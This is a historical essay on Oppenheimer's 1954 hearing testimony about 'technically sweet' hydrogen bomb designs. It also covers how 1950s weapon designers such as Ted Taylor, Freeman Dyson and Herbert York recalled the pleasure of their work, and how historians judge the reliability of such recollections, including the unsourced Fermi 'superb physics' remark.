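The second passage also clarifies the word "sweet" by using "tortured" as its opposite. A sweet design is one that fits together and makes sense, as well as one a physicist would enjoy. Oppenheimer may also have chosen such a vague word because, with Garrison in the room, he could not explain what was so good about the 1951 design. His lawyers had no security clearance, and earlier that Tuesday they had to leave the room while a witness discussed a secret report. The Department of Energy lists two separate volumes of classified testimony alongside the volume that contains the sentence.

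### The moral questions after 1949

Oppenheimer also told the board that after the objections in the two annexes of 1949, the committee considered "what to do and how to get on with it" in every report on the hydrogen bomb. The moral, ethical and political issues "were never again mentioned", he said, and the committee never again questioned the basic decisions under which it worked.

President Truman's order of January 1950 explains the scientists' silence better than fascination does, though people might quote this remark as evidence of fascination. The committee went quiet after the order, more than a year before anyone had a sweet design. During that year the programme looked bad. Oppenheimer said he thought it "looked sour", but that there had been many surprises and it was best to keep an open mind.

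On the other hand, the remark fits badly with his claim that people argue about what to do with a weapon once they have succeeded. By his own account, the humane problem remained in 1951, but the committee's reports did not take it up again, though the members may well have discussed it in private.

### A confession

Many people read Oppenheimer's famous sentence as an admission that scientists build first and think afterwards, and the case for that reading is strong. Nobody pushed him into saying it. His own lawyer was questioning him, he had just called speculation pointless, and he brought up the atomic bomb unasked. He also stated it as a general judgment, not one about a single meeting.

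His explanation of the 1949 advice strengthens the case. He told the board that the committee's objection was clearly that "we did not like the weapon". He said that "lack of feasibility is not the ground" for its recommendations, and that the bomb's high cost was not the main ground either. If the members disliked the weapon because it could destroy whole cities, a better design should have made them dislike it more. Gray seems to have expected this, but Oppenheimer told him that the opposite had happened.

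Because the 1949 hydrogen bomb programme made so little technical sense, Oppenheimer told Gray, it was "therefore possible to argue also" that one did not want the bomb even if one could have it. Few people quote this sentence, but it is probably the most revealing. The "therefore" suggests that the scientists could raise a moral objection only while the technical case was weak.

The strain of the hearing probably doesn't fully explain Oppenheimer's testimony, since he had told his colleagues at Los Alamos much the same in November 1945, when he called their work an "organic necessity".

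Still, Oppenheimer did not always talk as if a good idea were enough. When he discussed whether the committee had delayed the hydrogen bomb, he said it might have existed by 1947 or 1948 if the scientists had had good ideas in 1945, "and had we wanted to". Here he treated wanting the weapon as a separate condition from having good ideas for it.

### A judgment about the enemy and the weapon

Before he reached the famous sentence, Oppenheimer had already explained how he thought one should decide such things. He called the committee's opinions "total views", and listed what goes into them:

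- how good the weapon is
- what the enemy is likely to do
- what one can do with the weapon
- what the competition is
- how far the step is inevitable anyway

Oppenheimer probably meant the atomic bomb by "competition", since he had just spoken of the hydrogen bomb's competition with fission weapons. The list does not include how interesting the problem is.

Anyone who weighs these things could reasonably change his mind when the design changes. Oppenheimer said that in 1949 the committee thought an arms race in hydrogen bombs was worth avoiding even if the United States could stay ahead, because the country was "infinitely more vulnerable" than the Soviet Union and much less likely to use such weapons first. Since the Soviet atomic programme had been "quite imitative", he found it natural to think that the hydrogen programme would be too, and that the United States should not set the pace.

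This argument depends on the Soviets holding back if the Americans did. A workable and fairly simple design makes that much less likely, because Soviet physicists could find it too. American restraint would then make the United States no safer and could leave it facing the weapon without having it. Oppenheimer said almost exactly this. He thought that if the committee had had the technical insight he had in 1954, it would have found it "almost hopeless" to keep the bomb out of enemy hands, and might not even have suggested trying. He still believed that both countries would have been somewhat safer if neither had developed it.

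I think his full testimony shows that he was not indifferent to the consequences. He told the board that the use of these weapons against cities "has always bothered me", and that he had probably carried this concern into the committee's meetings. A 1954 Partisan Review essay on the hearing concluded that his moral and political views came from neither pacifism nor tenderness for the Soviet Union. It noted that people of very different politics had supported each of his reasons for opposing a crash programme.

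However, this account is hard to reconcile with Oppenheimer's statement that, with enough technical knowledge, the committee should have recommended going ahead "then or in 1948 or 1946 or 1945". In 1945 the Soviet Union did not have even an atomic bomb, and a panel of scientists that included Oppenheimer advised against the hydrogen bomb because of the human disaster it would cause. If knowing how to build the bomb would have been enough to reverse that advice, the Soviet Union mattered rather little to his argument.

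### A defence against the charges

Oppenheimer was also trying to save his reputation. The Commission had charged him with opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and afterwards, and in the same month Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was widely feared for his hunt for Communists, denounced him for delaying it. Oppenheimer had about a day to decide whether to face a hearing. Polenberg writes that he could have avoided one by giving up his consultant's contract, but felt this would concede that he was "unworthy".

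Oppenheimer's emphasis on the design helped him in several ways. It made his opposition in 1949 look like a reaction to a bad programme, and his support in 1951 look natural and wholehearted. It also answered the charge of delay. He said that the delay was "keyed in this case to the question of invention", which implied that the bomb came late because nobody had thought of a way to make it, not because of him. He named Teller as the principal inventor, but said that an idea of his own was probably in all of the devices. He denied ever talking anybody out of working on the bomb.

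Only one of the three people Oppenheimer had to convince was a scientist. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the index of the proceedings, lists Gray, a university president who had been Secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, a former company president; and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. They would have found a scientist's love of a good design easier to forgive than doubts about the President's policy.

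But if Oppenheimer had cared only about his defence, he would have defended himself much better. He could have said that the committee rejected the bomb because it would not work. Instead he volunteered that feasibility was not the reason. He also read aloud from the annex that called the weapon evil, though Fermi and Rabi had written it and he had not signed it, and he declined to say that the 1949 advice was simply wrong.

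Oppenheimer was in a much worse position by the time of the second passage. On 14 April Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, had humiliated him by making him admit that he once told security officers "a cock-and-bull story" about an approach by a Soviet contact. Two days later Oppenheimer told Gray the same thing about the hydrogen bomb as he had told Garrison. He stressed his support for the 1951 programme because he was defending himself, but since his account did not change, he probably believed what he said about it.

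The argument about the enemy best explains why Oppenheimer thought in 1951 that the United States should build the hydrogen bomb. It doesn't explain his famous sentence very well, since that sentence mentions no enemy and applies to the atomic bomb too. He seems to have had a respectable strategic reason for going ahead, and also to have noticed that neither he nor his colleagues felt much like arguing once the design was good enough.

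### "I do not think anybody opposed making it"

Oppenheimer's statement about the atomic bomb is nearly true if we take "making" literally. Rotblat left the project, and some scientists had hesitated before joining, but the Chicago petition and poll concerned the bomb's use. Almost nobody campaigned to stop the work. Still, Oppenheimer had gone to Robert Wilson's meeting in early 1945, so he knew that some of his staff had asked why they were still making the bomb.

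Oppenheimer was less accurate about the order of events. Scientists were debating what to do with the atomic bomb before the Trinity test, in the Franck report, the Chicago poll and Szilard's petition. His scientific panel also advised in favour of military use a month before the test, so he had taken a side before he knew that implosion worked.

The atomic bomb wasn't especially sweet either, for most of the project. In the summer of 1944 the plutonium bomb looked close to hopeless, and the laboratory kept going because of the war.

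Oppenheimer tended to remember more agreement than there had been. He also told the board that there was "a surprising unanimity" against an all-out hydrogen bomb programme in October 1949. Robb pressed him on whether everybody on the committee had felt that way, and Time reported that he had "additional difficulty" with the question. Glenn Seaborg, one of the nine members, was in Europe at the time. The word "anybody" in Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb may also overstate the agreement.

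### What the other scientists told the board

Oppenheimer had predicted that his colleagues would disagree about whether the 1951 design would have changed the 1949 report. Hans Bethe, who was not on the committee, came closest to supporting him when he said that his own attitude "might have been different". But Bethe's reason was that the Soviets could build the weapon too. He also told the board that he and his colleagues began to think about moral implications only when the atomic bomb fell on Japan. This fits Oppenheimer's claim that people build first and argue afterwards, though Bethe attributed the delay to the pressure of the job rather than the appeal of the problem.

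Enrico Fermi gave less support. He had planned to try for a ban first and build the bomb only if that failed, and he could follow that plan whether or not the design appealed to him.

James Conant's objections were political and strategic as well as technical, so a better design would have answered only some of them. According to Oppenheimer, Conant warned him before the October meeting that going all out for the hydrogen bomb would be a great mistake, and said he would oppose it "as folly" if it came before the committee. Conant had therefore made up his mind before Fermi reviewed the technical position for the members.

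In his best-known answer, Isidor Rabi pointed to Oppenheimer's record. "We have an A-bomb", he told the board, and asked what more it wanted, "mermaids?" He thought that if the government no longer wanted Oppenheimer's advice, it could stop consulting him. Rabi was asking the board to judge his friend by his technical success, the weapons he had helped to produce.

John von Neumann described the war years differently. He said that they had all "got suddenly in contact with a universe we had not known before", and were dealing with something that could blow up the world. This sounds more like bewilderment than fascination. People who don't know how to think about a new power may also put off moral questions, whether or not they find the work delightful.

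Hartley Rowe, an engineer who had signed the majority annex with Oppenheimer, told the board that he did not like to see women and children "killed wholesale" because men were too stupid to keep out of war. No improvement in the design would answer that moral objection. The physicist Jerrold Zacharias, by contrast, said there was no time for the question of morality when one was trying to think how to fight.

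None of these witnesses said that a beautiful design had made him stop arguing. We have only Oppenheimer's word that this happened to scientists in general, and it may have been truer of him than of the people he was speaking for.

### Thorpe and his critics' Oppenheimer

In the sociological biography *Oppenheimer*, Thorpe (2006) traces the problem to how scientists understand their job. He starts with the sociologist Max Weber, who argued in a 1918 lecture that science as a vocation means keeping facts apart from values. A scientist can say what is true and what would follow from a given action, but it is not his job to say which ends are good. Weber wanted to protect science from politics, but Thorpe objects that this division also makes scientists easy for a government to use, because it gives them no professional reason to refuse.

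Thorpe finds a similar ethic in Oppenheimer, who separated the technical question from the humane one in his testimony to Gray. The technical question was settled because the design was sweet, and the humane question came later. On this view, the remark reflects how a whole profession had learned to think about its responsibilities more than it reflects Oppenheimer's personal weakness for elegant physics. Thorpe argues that Oppenheimer had "internalized the culture and mentality of the national-security state", even though that state then turned on him.

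Other historians see more independence in him. In Thorpe's summary, Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin treat him as an authentic voice of American liberalism, and Priscilla McMillan treats him as a defeated moderating voice in foreign policy. The Federation of American Scientists quotes McMillan's complaint that the hearing "undermined respect for independent scientific thinking". Silvan Schweber is harder on Oppenheimer but explains his failings differently from Thorpe. He thinks Oppenheimer was "too fractured an individual" to handle the dilemmas of Hiroshima and the Cold War, and he offers Bethe as a better model of a responsible scientist.

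Comparing Oppenheimer with Bethe helps to choose between these explanations. Both men opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and helped with it after the new design appeared, which suggests that personality was not decisive. But Bethe went on saying that he had inner troubles about the work, while Oppenheimer's committee stopped mentioning the moral issues. Thorpe's explanation fits that silence rather well but fits the 1949 report badly, because in it the members made the kind of moral judgment that Weber's scientist leaves to others.

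The board that took away Oppenheimer's clearance objected to his moral concern. According to Thorpe, a key message of its finding was that scientists overstep their authority when they concern themselves with the ethical consequences of their work, because in a democracy elected representatives should decide on ends. Later readers, by contrast, have often condemned Oppenheimer for leaving the moral question until too late.

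### The shorter quotation

The government published the transcript in June 1954, in 992 densely printed pages, and soon ran out of copies. Polenberg's 2002 edition contains about a quarter of the text. In the table of contents and the heading above the passage, Polenberg shortens Oppenheimer's sentence to "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". The testimony below the heading gives the full sentence, but a reader in a hurry might copy the heading.

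The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton later applied this shortened form to his own work. It omits "it is my judgment in these things", which marked the remark as one man's opinion, and the argument that was supposed to follow technical success. Without those words the sentence sounds like advice. It also doesn't mention that Oppenheimer was talking about the hydrogen bomb, so someone who knows him only as the director of Los Alamos will naturally assume that he was describing the work there in 1945.

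Polenberg shortens the second passage in the same way. His heading ends with Oppenheimer's remark that the 1951 programme was technically so sweet that "you could not argue about that". It omits the next sentence, in which Oppenheimer told Gray that the remaining issues were the military, political and humane problems of what to do with the weapon once they had it.

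## Bomb designers of the 1950s and 1960s on the pleasure of their work

Designers of nuclear weapons in the 1950s had the Soviet Union to fear rather than Hitler, and they already knew that an atomic bomb would work. The fullest account of what they enjoyed about the work comes from Ted Taylor, who designed fission bombs at Los Alamos from 1949 to 1956.

Taylor told his story in a memoir he half finished in 1986 and in a 1992 interview with the historian Richard Rhodes, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Ted Taylor's Interview*. By then he was campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons. People who have given something up often remember it as an addiction, so he may have remembered the thrill as stronger than it was. But much of what he says about his motives is unflattering, and some of it matches letters he wrote at the time.

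### A vow and a job

Taylor was a midshipman in New York with a new degree in physics when he heard about Hiroshima. The other midshipmen asked him how such a small bomb could cause such a large explosion. He had no idea, because he had never heard of nuclear fission. That afternoon he wrote home that he was determined never to have anything to do with nuclear weapons.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Taylor and two friends proposed that the world's nuclear physicists go on strike until governments had arranged to abolish the bomb. They got the proposal to Oppenheimer, who told them to burn it because people might take them for Communists. Taylor soon lost interest.

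In 1949 Taylor failed his preliminary examination for the second time, which ended his hopes of a doctorate at Berkeley. His wife Caro was expecting their first child. Robert Serber, for whom he had worked for three years, recommended him to Los Alamos, and its Theoretical Division offered him $375 a month, nearly four times what he was earning, to work on neutron diffusion. Taylor accepted without hesitation. He wrote that he did not know whether the job involved weapons "and didn't ask".

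He admitted that he had known full well what Los Alamos was for, but by not asking, he could keep his vow for a few more weeks. He went because he needed the money and had just been told he was no good at what he wanted to do, not because bombs fascinated him. He also expected interesting physics, and he liked the look of the mountains in a film that friends had shown him.

### The answer he gave his mother

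Taylor arrived in November 1949. On his first afternoon, a colleague showed him how to read computer listings of the shock waves in a new implosion design. Within weeks he was completely absorbed in the work, and he had no misgivings about its purpose.

Caro did. She was furious one morning when the kitchen radio announced that President Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and Taylor remarked that he had been wondering when that news would come out. She never again told him at Los Alamos how she felt about his work, but his mother kept writing to ask why he was working on something meant to kill as many people as possible.

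Taylor replied that American and Soviet bomb designers were the world's front line of peacemakers because they were making war unthinkable. In a letter to his parents, quoted in Sheff's late-1980s interview *Theodore B. Taylor*, he wrote that if people did not yet see this, the only thing to do was to "develop a bomb which will leave no doubt in anyone's mind".

Many intelligent people believed in deterrence, and Taylor recalled that his colleagues, Congress and the press all encouraged him. But he also called himself "highly skilled at rationalizing what I want to do". In another part of the interview from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he said he had used the deterrence argument only when answering his mother. He later came to think his doubts had been there all along, "smothered by the intensely thrilling nature of my work".

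Feynman said that it had never occurred to him to reconsider. Taylor could hardly avoid the question, because Caro had objected once and his mother kept raising it. His fascination seems to have made him satisfied with an answer he had not examined very hard, that atomic bombs had made war unthinkable. The Korean War, which began seven months after he arrived, obviously cast doubt on this. He and the physicist George Gamow responded by looking for ways to use atomic bombs in it.

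### Pushing the limits

For the heavy calculations, Taylor gave the head of the computing facility a few numbers describing a new design, and several weeks later he received a four-inch pile of printed results. He pored over these for hours, and never quite lost his amazement at the pressures and densities they listed for the inside of an implosion. He could judge some ideas on paper within days, and since he worked on several at once, he always had something new to look at.

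Taylor wrote that none of his ideas was fundamentally new. He liked to take a known design and see how far it could go, looking for the lightest complete bomb, the smallest amount of plutonium that would explode, or the narrowest bomb the Army could fire from a gun. Bethe had specified a rather conservative implosion system for the stockpile, and Taylor kept trying to find out how thin he could make its tamper, the layer around the core that reflects neutrons and briefly holds the explosion together. He started a list of possible improvements within two weeks of arriving, and it was at its longest when he left seven years later.

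Taylor's pleasure in his work was rather different from what Oppenheimer described in his remark about a technically sweet design. Taylor had an endless supply of small problems rather than one beautiful solution, and about once a year a test gave him the answer to some of them. His work had no stopping point like Trinity, when many of the wartime staff of Los Alamos noticed they were tired and began to worry.

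He also loved explosions. He saw his first nuclear test at Eniwetok in April 1951 and tried to shake off his exhilaration and think about what it meant, but failed. "It was just plain thrilling", he wrote. Within half an hour, radioactive particles were rattling on the roof of the beach house behind him, and he needed four or five showers to get most of them out of his hair. He told Rhodes that he had made explosives in a home laboratory as a boy and was attracted to destroying things, though not to killing people. He had come to regard this attraction as an incurable disease he was born with. If he was right, his case tells us less about physicists in general.

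A nuclear test could also win over someone who had not designed a weapon. In *At Los Alamos*, Jeremy Bernstein describes a summer job at the laboratory in 1957, when nobody had any work for him and he spent his time on a problem in particle physics. He asked to watch two tests in Nevada and paid his own way. Between the two tests, the head of the Theoretical Division handed him the plutonium core of a bomb, which was warm and about the size of a bowling ball. Bernstein came back feeling that he belonged to a secret world, and he said he had learned to love the bomb. Since he had not worked on the weapons, the spectacle and the secrecy must have been enough to win him over. Over the following years he realised how foolish he had been.

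### Confidence, company and power

Taylor also counted confidence among the rewards, and said he had more of it within six months of reaching Los Alamos than ever before. In another part of *Ted Taylor's Interview*, he told Rhodes that his ego "went into orbit" after two months there and had never come down.

In the spring of 1950 he worked out that several questions about a new bomb could be answered separately in small tests, instead of together in one big test. Teller liked the idea and had him present it to the laboratory's senior managers, although he was new and had no doctorate. The idea became the basis of the first series of tests in Nevada. Fermi, Bethe and von Neumann used to stop at his office and ask what was new. He thought he was learning physics faster, and from a better faculty, than he could have in any graduate school.

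Taylor also felt powerful. In the autumn of 1950 he spent several weeks in Washington with aerial photographs of Soviet cities, drawing circles to show how far the damage from bombs of different sizes would reach. Some of the circles were for the Super Oralloy Bomb, a very large fission bomb he wanted to build. He felt exhilarated when one took in many more targets than existing bombs could, and he told Sheff he was disappointed when it did not cover all of Moscow. His second daughter was born in Los Alamos during those weeks, while he sat in a hotel bar, angry with himself for being away and still thinking about the circles.

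Taylor and Gamow had already written "What the World Needs is a Good Two Kiloton Bomb", a paper that proposed small weapons for use against North Korean troops. Then China entered the war and massed some 300,000 soldiers in one area. Taylor drew his large circles there too, and the two men began promoting both kinds of bomb. Looking back, he thought the Chinese troops had mainly given him a reason to go around talking about something he was proud of, which he called "my bomb".

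It is hard to say how much of this was fascination. Taylor had just failed twice, and once Fermi took an interest in his ideas, he would probably have found almost any problem absorbing. He also feared war with the Soviet Union, and talked so much at home about what a bomb would do to Los Alamos that he terrified his children. But he remembered feeling no pressure when the Korean War began, only eagerness to see how his designs would turn out.

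He left in 1956, as absorbed in the work as ever and still without reservations about the bombs. He felt that secret work did not bring him enough recognition, and he and Caro had misgivings about bringing up children in a town with such a narrow purpose.

### How Taylor changed his mind

In 1964 Taylor took a senior job at the Pentagon, managing research on the effects of nuclear weapons. For the first time he could find out how many weapons the United States had and where it kept them, and the numbers shocked him. He learned that radiation from distant nuclear explosions could disable the guidance systems of American missiles. When he explained this to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the chairman turned pale and asked his colleagues whether it was true. Taylor also heard officials tell Congress things he was sure they knew were false.

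The war in Vietnam affected him most. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam heavily in early 1965, he lost what remained of his belief that nuclear weapons prevented major wars. By late 1965 he had turned against the weapons. He told Sheff that the change had come with no tears and no flash of light.

He should have learned the same lesson from Korea fifteen years earlier. By 1965 he knew much more about the weapons and the people in charge of them, which may be enough to explain the difference. But he had also stopped designing bombs. At the Pentagon he had ideas for new experiments but no time or facilities to work them out, and he decided he could not achieve much in middle management. His doubts returned when the work had stopped being fun, which fits his own explanation that the thrill had suppressed them.

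Years later, on his first visit to Moscow, Taylor stood among wedding parties in Red Square and began to cry when he realised he was standing almost exactly where he had put the point of his compass in 1950.

### Dyson and the "glitter" of nuclear weapons

Freeman Dyson, an English-born theoretical physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, said in Jon Else's film *The Day After Trinity* (1981) that he had felt "the glitter of nuclear weapons" himself, and that it was "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist". As quoted in WIST (2022), a collection of quotations, he spoke of releasing the energy that fuels the stars and lifting "a million tons of rock into the sky". He thought this gave people an illusion of unlimited power, and blamed the resulting "technical arrogance" for much of the world's trouble.

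Dyson had come to nuclear explosives through Project Orion, a plan to drive a spaceship through the solar system by setting off a series of nuclear explosions behind it. In 1958 he took a year's leave to work on it with Taylor at the company General Atomic in California. Each explosion would throw material against a flat plate at the bottom of the ship, and shock absorbers would spread out the push. Dyson and Taylor talked seriously of sending more than a hundred explorers as far as the moons of Saturn.

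Orion was not a weapon, but the team needed computer programs from Los Alamos to design its explosives, and their work suggested new weapons that would strengthen some effects of an explosion and suppress others. To please the Air Force, which paid for much of the project, Taylor half-heartedly supported military uses, and the team built a wooden model of Orion as a space battleship. President Kennedy was appalled when he saw the model, which Dyson had thought a mistake from the start.

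His enthusiasm for Orion gave him a stake in nuclear policy because, as The Wire Science points out, a treaty banning atmospheric tests would have made the ship impossible. In February 1961 the council of the Federation of American Scientists met in New York to discuss a test ban. Dyson (2016) quotes a letter he wrote that month, saying he had gone there "determined to make my voice heard".

Dyson's word "irresistible" is too strong. Rabi thought the atomic bomb was a great adventure but chose to work on radar, and Rotblat left the project before the first bomb was finished. As far as Taylor knew, Serber did no bomb work after the war, possibly for reasons of conscience. Dyson may have been describing only his own feelings.

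Only a year later, Dyson explained Oppenheimer very differently, emphasizing duty and saying little about the beauty of the physics. *Bombs and Poetry* (Dyson, 1982) offers Oppenheimer as an example of how people "get hooked on weaponry", and focuses on discipline and the romance of soldiering. In 1932 Oppenheimer had written to his brother that people should be grateful for things that demand discipline, including war. In October 1944 he assured General Groves that the laboratory was under a directive to produce weapons and would rigorously adhere to it. Dyson thought the scientists did not stop when Germany surrendered because Oppenheimer, as their director, had put military authority above personal judgment on their behalf.

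### Los Alamos and Livermore

From September 1952 the designers at Los Alamos had rivals at a second weapons laboratory, in a disused naval air station at Livermore, California. Ernest Lawrence, at Berkeley, had asked a former student, thirty-year-old Herbert York, whether the country needed one. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Herbert F. York* (2007), York recalls touring the country to ask people's opinions and deciding that it was not a bad idea, though he did not remember thinking it urgent. He was in charge of the new laboratory when it opened.

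York made it a policy to work on extremes, such as the largest bomb he and his colleagues could think of, the smallest and the narrowest, without waiting for Washington to ask. He said the rationale was "simply technical optimism". They were young and brash, and they thought a new technology must have many unexplored branches. Lawrence believed in working at the frontiers of pure science, and York hoped the policy would be the equivalent for weapons.

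Livermore's first test, in 1953, was so weak that part of the tower holding the device was still standing. People at Los Alamos laughed openly, and York's successors kept a photograph of the stump in the director's office for decades. The laboratory's first hydrogen device fizzled the next year. Taylor remembered that his colleagues were still cheering in 1956, when another Livermore bomb barely blew the top off its tower.

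John Foster, who ran the work on fission bombs at Livermore, was the most competitive of them. According to York, he would find out what Los Alamos was doing and then make a slightly more daring version. Los Alamos was annoyed, and York told him to build something different. "You can't make them round", he said. Foster turned to non-spherical bombs, which could fit inside artillery shells and worked very well.

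Taylor was designing small battlefield weapons at the same time, and he told Rhodes that people thought of him and Foster as rivals, though he was not sure whether Foster did. He also had competitors at Los Alamos, a friendly group in another division that was trying to make bombs smaller.

Bradbury, who still directed Los Alamos, complained privately that Livermore had promised to be different but was only doing what his own staff would have done anyway. If he was right, the rivalry produced the same weapons sooner. York thought Livermore's small fission triggers for hydrogen bombs were a real step forward. Each man was defending his own laboratory, and both may have been partly right.

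### Weapons that nobody had requested

Taylor believed that the people he called "weaponeers" did more than presidents or generals to drive the arms race in the 1950s. A designer would notice that he could make a bomb strong enough to hit concrete, go deep into the ground and then explode. Somebody would ask what it might be good for, somebody else would suggest submarine bases, and before long the Air Force would want one. Taylor never had to argue that the Russians would otherwise develop such weapons first, but he understood that someone had to keep making that argument.

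The military was sometimes vague about what it wanted. Raemer Schreiber, who headed the weapons division at Los Alamos, once came back from Washington and summed up its wishes for the staff in two equations: the bomb's mass should equal zero and its yield should equal infinity.

York's best example is Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile. Because of his policy of extremes, Livermore was working on a small, narrow warhead for it before the Navy said it wanted one. But the Navy did want it, so the designers had anticipated a military need as much as they had created one.

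The contest to build a "clean" hydrogen bomb, one with less fallout, led to designs further from what the armed forces could use. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* record that Livermore's entry weighed six tons and Los Alamos's more than eight, while the planned missiles needed much lighter warheads. Reducing fallout was still a reasonable aim.

Some tests were never meant to produce a usable weapon. Fermi used to say that Los Alamos was not pushing hard enough, because it had never had a failure. About a year later it produced one, a bomb with so little plutonium that it hardly exploded. Reporters had come to watch, and by Taylor's account the next day's newspapers announced that the United States had developed a baby atomic bomb. Taylor thought this failure started the public debate about battlefield nuclear weapons.

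York, however, described a formal system in which the Pentagon set at least ten requirements for each new weapon, including its weight, safety and reliability. He had to justify every test and estimate its cost, and President Eisenhower personally approved each one. When Livermore proposed a bomb of perhaps fifty megatons, it was told that bombs were "too big already", but York could remember no other refusal.

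There was also a serious military case for small bombs. By late 1950, Army officers were asking Taylor for a bomb they could fire from a cannon. Dyson recounts that Oppenheimer travelled to Paris in November 1951 to urge battlefield weapons on Eisenhower, who then commanded American forces in Europe. The Air Force's war plan called for obliterating Soviet cities, and Oppenheimer told Dyson long afterwards that anything was better than that plan.

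Even so, one of the weapons that followed was the Davy Crockett, a nuclear mortar Taylor had worked on, which soldiers were supposed to carry in jeeps. The Army eventually withdrew it because it could not keep such scattered weapons safe.

Rivalry between the laboratories can't have started this, since Taylor was making his list of improvements three years before Livermore opened. It probably increased the number of designs and made both laboratories hurry. Taylor and York may also have overstated the designers' influence, since blaming oneself for the arms race means claiming a large part in it, and Taylor admitted how much he had enjoyed feeling important.

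### York and Lawrence on regret

York enjoyed his work too. He left most of the detailed design to others, but said he was in close touch with the people who did it. He campaigned against the arms race from the 1960s, according to The Week's *Herbert York*, but does not seem to have regretted what he had done. In 1978 he was still proud of separating uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. "Not only did we complete the project", he said, "but we ended the war."

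He was equally comfortable about Livermore when he spoke to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project in 2004. He said the laboratory did applied science and left foreign policy to the government. He rejected the charge that its scientists had been careless about fallout, saying they were very concerned but did not know enough. He doubted that firing them all and hiring philosophers would have worked any better.

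York said he had always known that atomic bombs had a "downside". He accepted that the country needed them for the time being but thought they could never bring lasting peace. Taylor had told himself that the bombs would abolish war, and when he stopped believing it, he had nothing left to justify his work. York had expected less of them, so he could oppose the arms race without rejecting his own past.

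Lawrence had even fewer doubts. In a later interview with the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, York recalled that when Oppenheimer said physicists had known sin, Lawrence replied that he was a physicist and had never done anything in physics that caused him to know sin. When York mentioned Oppenheimer's concerns about the bomb, Lawrence told him to keep his nose to the grindstone, and York did.

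## What historians and psychologists say kept scientists working

Enrico Fermi probably never told colleagues who objected to the atomic bomb, "Don't bother me with your conscientious scruples! After all, the thing's superb physics!" The famous remark puts fascination ahead of moral doubt more bluntly than anything Oppenheimer said. It comes from *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, a popular history by the journalist Robert Jungk, published in German in 1956 and in English in 1958.

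### The remark about "superb physics"

Jungk thought that the scientists' "powers of political and moral imagination failed them" at the crucial moment. A reviewer for The Spectator, who quoted the phrase in June 1958, found Jungk's portraits of the scientists fascinating but doubted that he was always fair to them. Fermi's remark suits Jungk's thesis so well that it deserves some suspicion.

The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis traces the remark as far back as he can in *The Thing Is Superb Physics* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). Jungk gave no source for it, or for anything else in his book, and Fermi, who had died in November 1954, could not correct him. The English wording is by the translator, James Cleugh, and the German is closer to "such beautiful physics". Cleugh worked fast and apparently never saw Jungk's source material. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck had Fermi say the line in *Command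 the Morning*, her fictional account of the project, which helped make it famous.

Jungk wrote that Fermi "always" answered objections this way in the weeks before the Trinity test. But Emilio Segrè, probably Fermi's closest friend and collaborator, wrote that Fermi was not vocal and that even close friends did not always know his views. If Fermi had been repeating the line for weeks, Segrè would surely have heard it. Lewis also identified three meetings at Los Alamos about the politics or ethics of the bomb and could find nobody who remembered Fermi attending any of them.

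Jungk was careless with other facts too. The physicist Edward Condon found a serious error in nearly every anecdote he could check from personal knowledge. Robert Wilson, who had organised one of the three meetings, reviewed the book for Scientific American and pointed out that Jungk had named the wrong winner of the bet on the size of the Trinity explosion. He complained that readers could never tell whether a fact came from a conversation, an unpublished paper or Jungk's "own vivid imagination". Jungk also claimed that the German physicists had held back from the bomb for reasons of conscience, and a callous Fermi made a good contrast with them. He later withdrew the claim about the Germans.

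Jungk did have a source, a memoir by Fermi's wife, Laura, for the story that Fermi was too shaken after Trinity to drive himself home. The story fits a description quoted by the historian Jackson Lears in the London Review of Books, in which Fermi "seemed shrunken and aged, made of old parchment". Segrè sometimes thought Fermi believed that only physics would last once the noise and excitement were forgotten, and somebody may have turned an impression like that into a quotation. But the line is unsourced and Jungk's book is unreliable, so it is not good evidence of what Fermi thought in 1945. Fermi also signed the strongest moral objection to the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

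### Memories from the 1980s

The other well-known statements about fascination are at least genuine. Wilson, Freeman Dyson, Feynman, Rotblat and Ted Taylor made most of theirs in the 1980s. All of them were looking back decades later and had reasons to exaggerate the fascination.

Regret is one reason these scientists said they were carried away. A person who has come to think his work was wrong has to explain why he did it, and "I was carried away" sounds honest and is easier to live with than "I wanted the job" or "I did not care". Several of these men also meant it as a warning to younger scientists.

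Hindsight also affected how the scientists remembered the work. By 1980 they knew that Germany had never come close to building a bomb, so the fear that had seemed obvious in 1942 was hard to feel again. They also knew that implosion had worked, so a year of confusion and failed experiments could look like an adventure with a good ending.

Film-makers then chose among the people who were still alive and willing to talk. Wilson's remark that he and his colleagues seemed to have been "programmed" and Dyson's remark about the "glitter" of nuclear weapons both come from Jon Else's *The Day After Trinity*, although Dyson had no part in the wartime project. Los Alamos probably had many physicists who did their jobs and were pleased that the bomb worked, but a troubled and eloquent physicist is more useful to a director. There were also large protests against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s,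 and audiences wanted to know how scientists could have made them.

However, regret and hindsight can't have created the whole idea. Edward Teller wrote in July 1945 that he worked because the problems interested him, and Norris Bradbury told his staff that October that another test might be fun. Teller's account also changed in the opposite way from Taylor's. In old age Teller, who had never turned against the weapons, talked about fear of the Nazis, which he had not mentioned in 1945. It seems that people remembered the thrill if they had repented and the danger if they had not. Late recollections are therefore good evidence of what fascination felt like, but poor evidence of how much it mattered compared with other motives.

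### The assumption that the bomb would be used

In the 1970s, historians with access to newly opened government papers began to look less at the scientists and more at the officials above them. Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin both argued in 1975 that Roosevelt's government built the bomb assuming that it was a legitimate weapon and that the United States would use it when it was ready. Truman inherited this assumption along with the project, and the people close to him had little reason to question it.

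This assumption did not depend on Germany. In May 1943 the committee that supervised the project was already discussing the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as a first target. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against the Japanese. Their wording leaves more room for doubt than the historians' argument suggests, but the officials who met in the spring of 1945 mostly discussed how to use the bomb rather than whether to use it.

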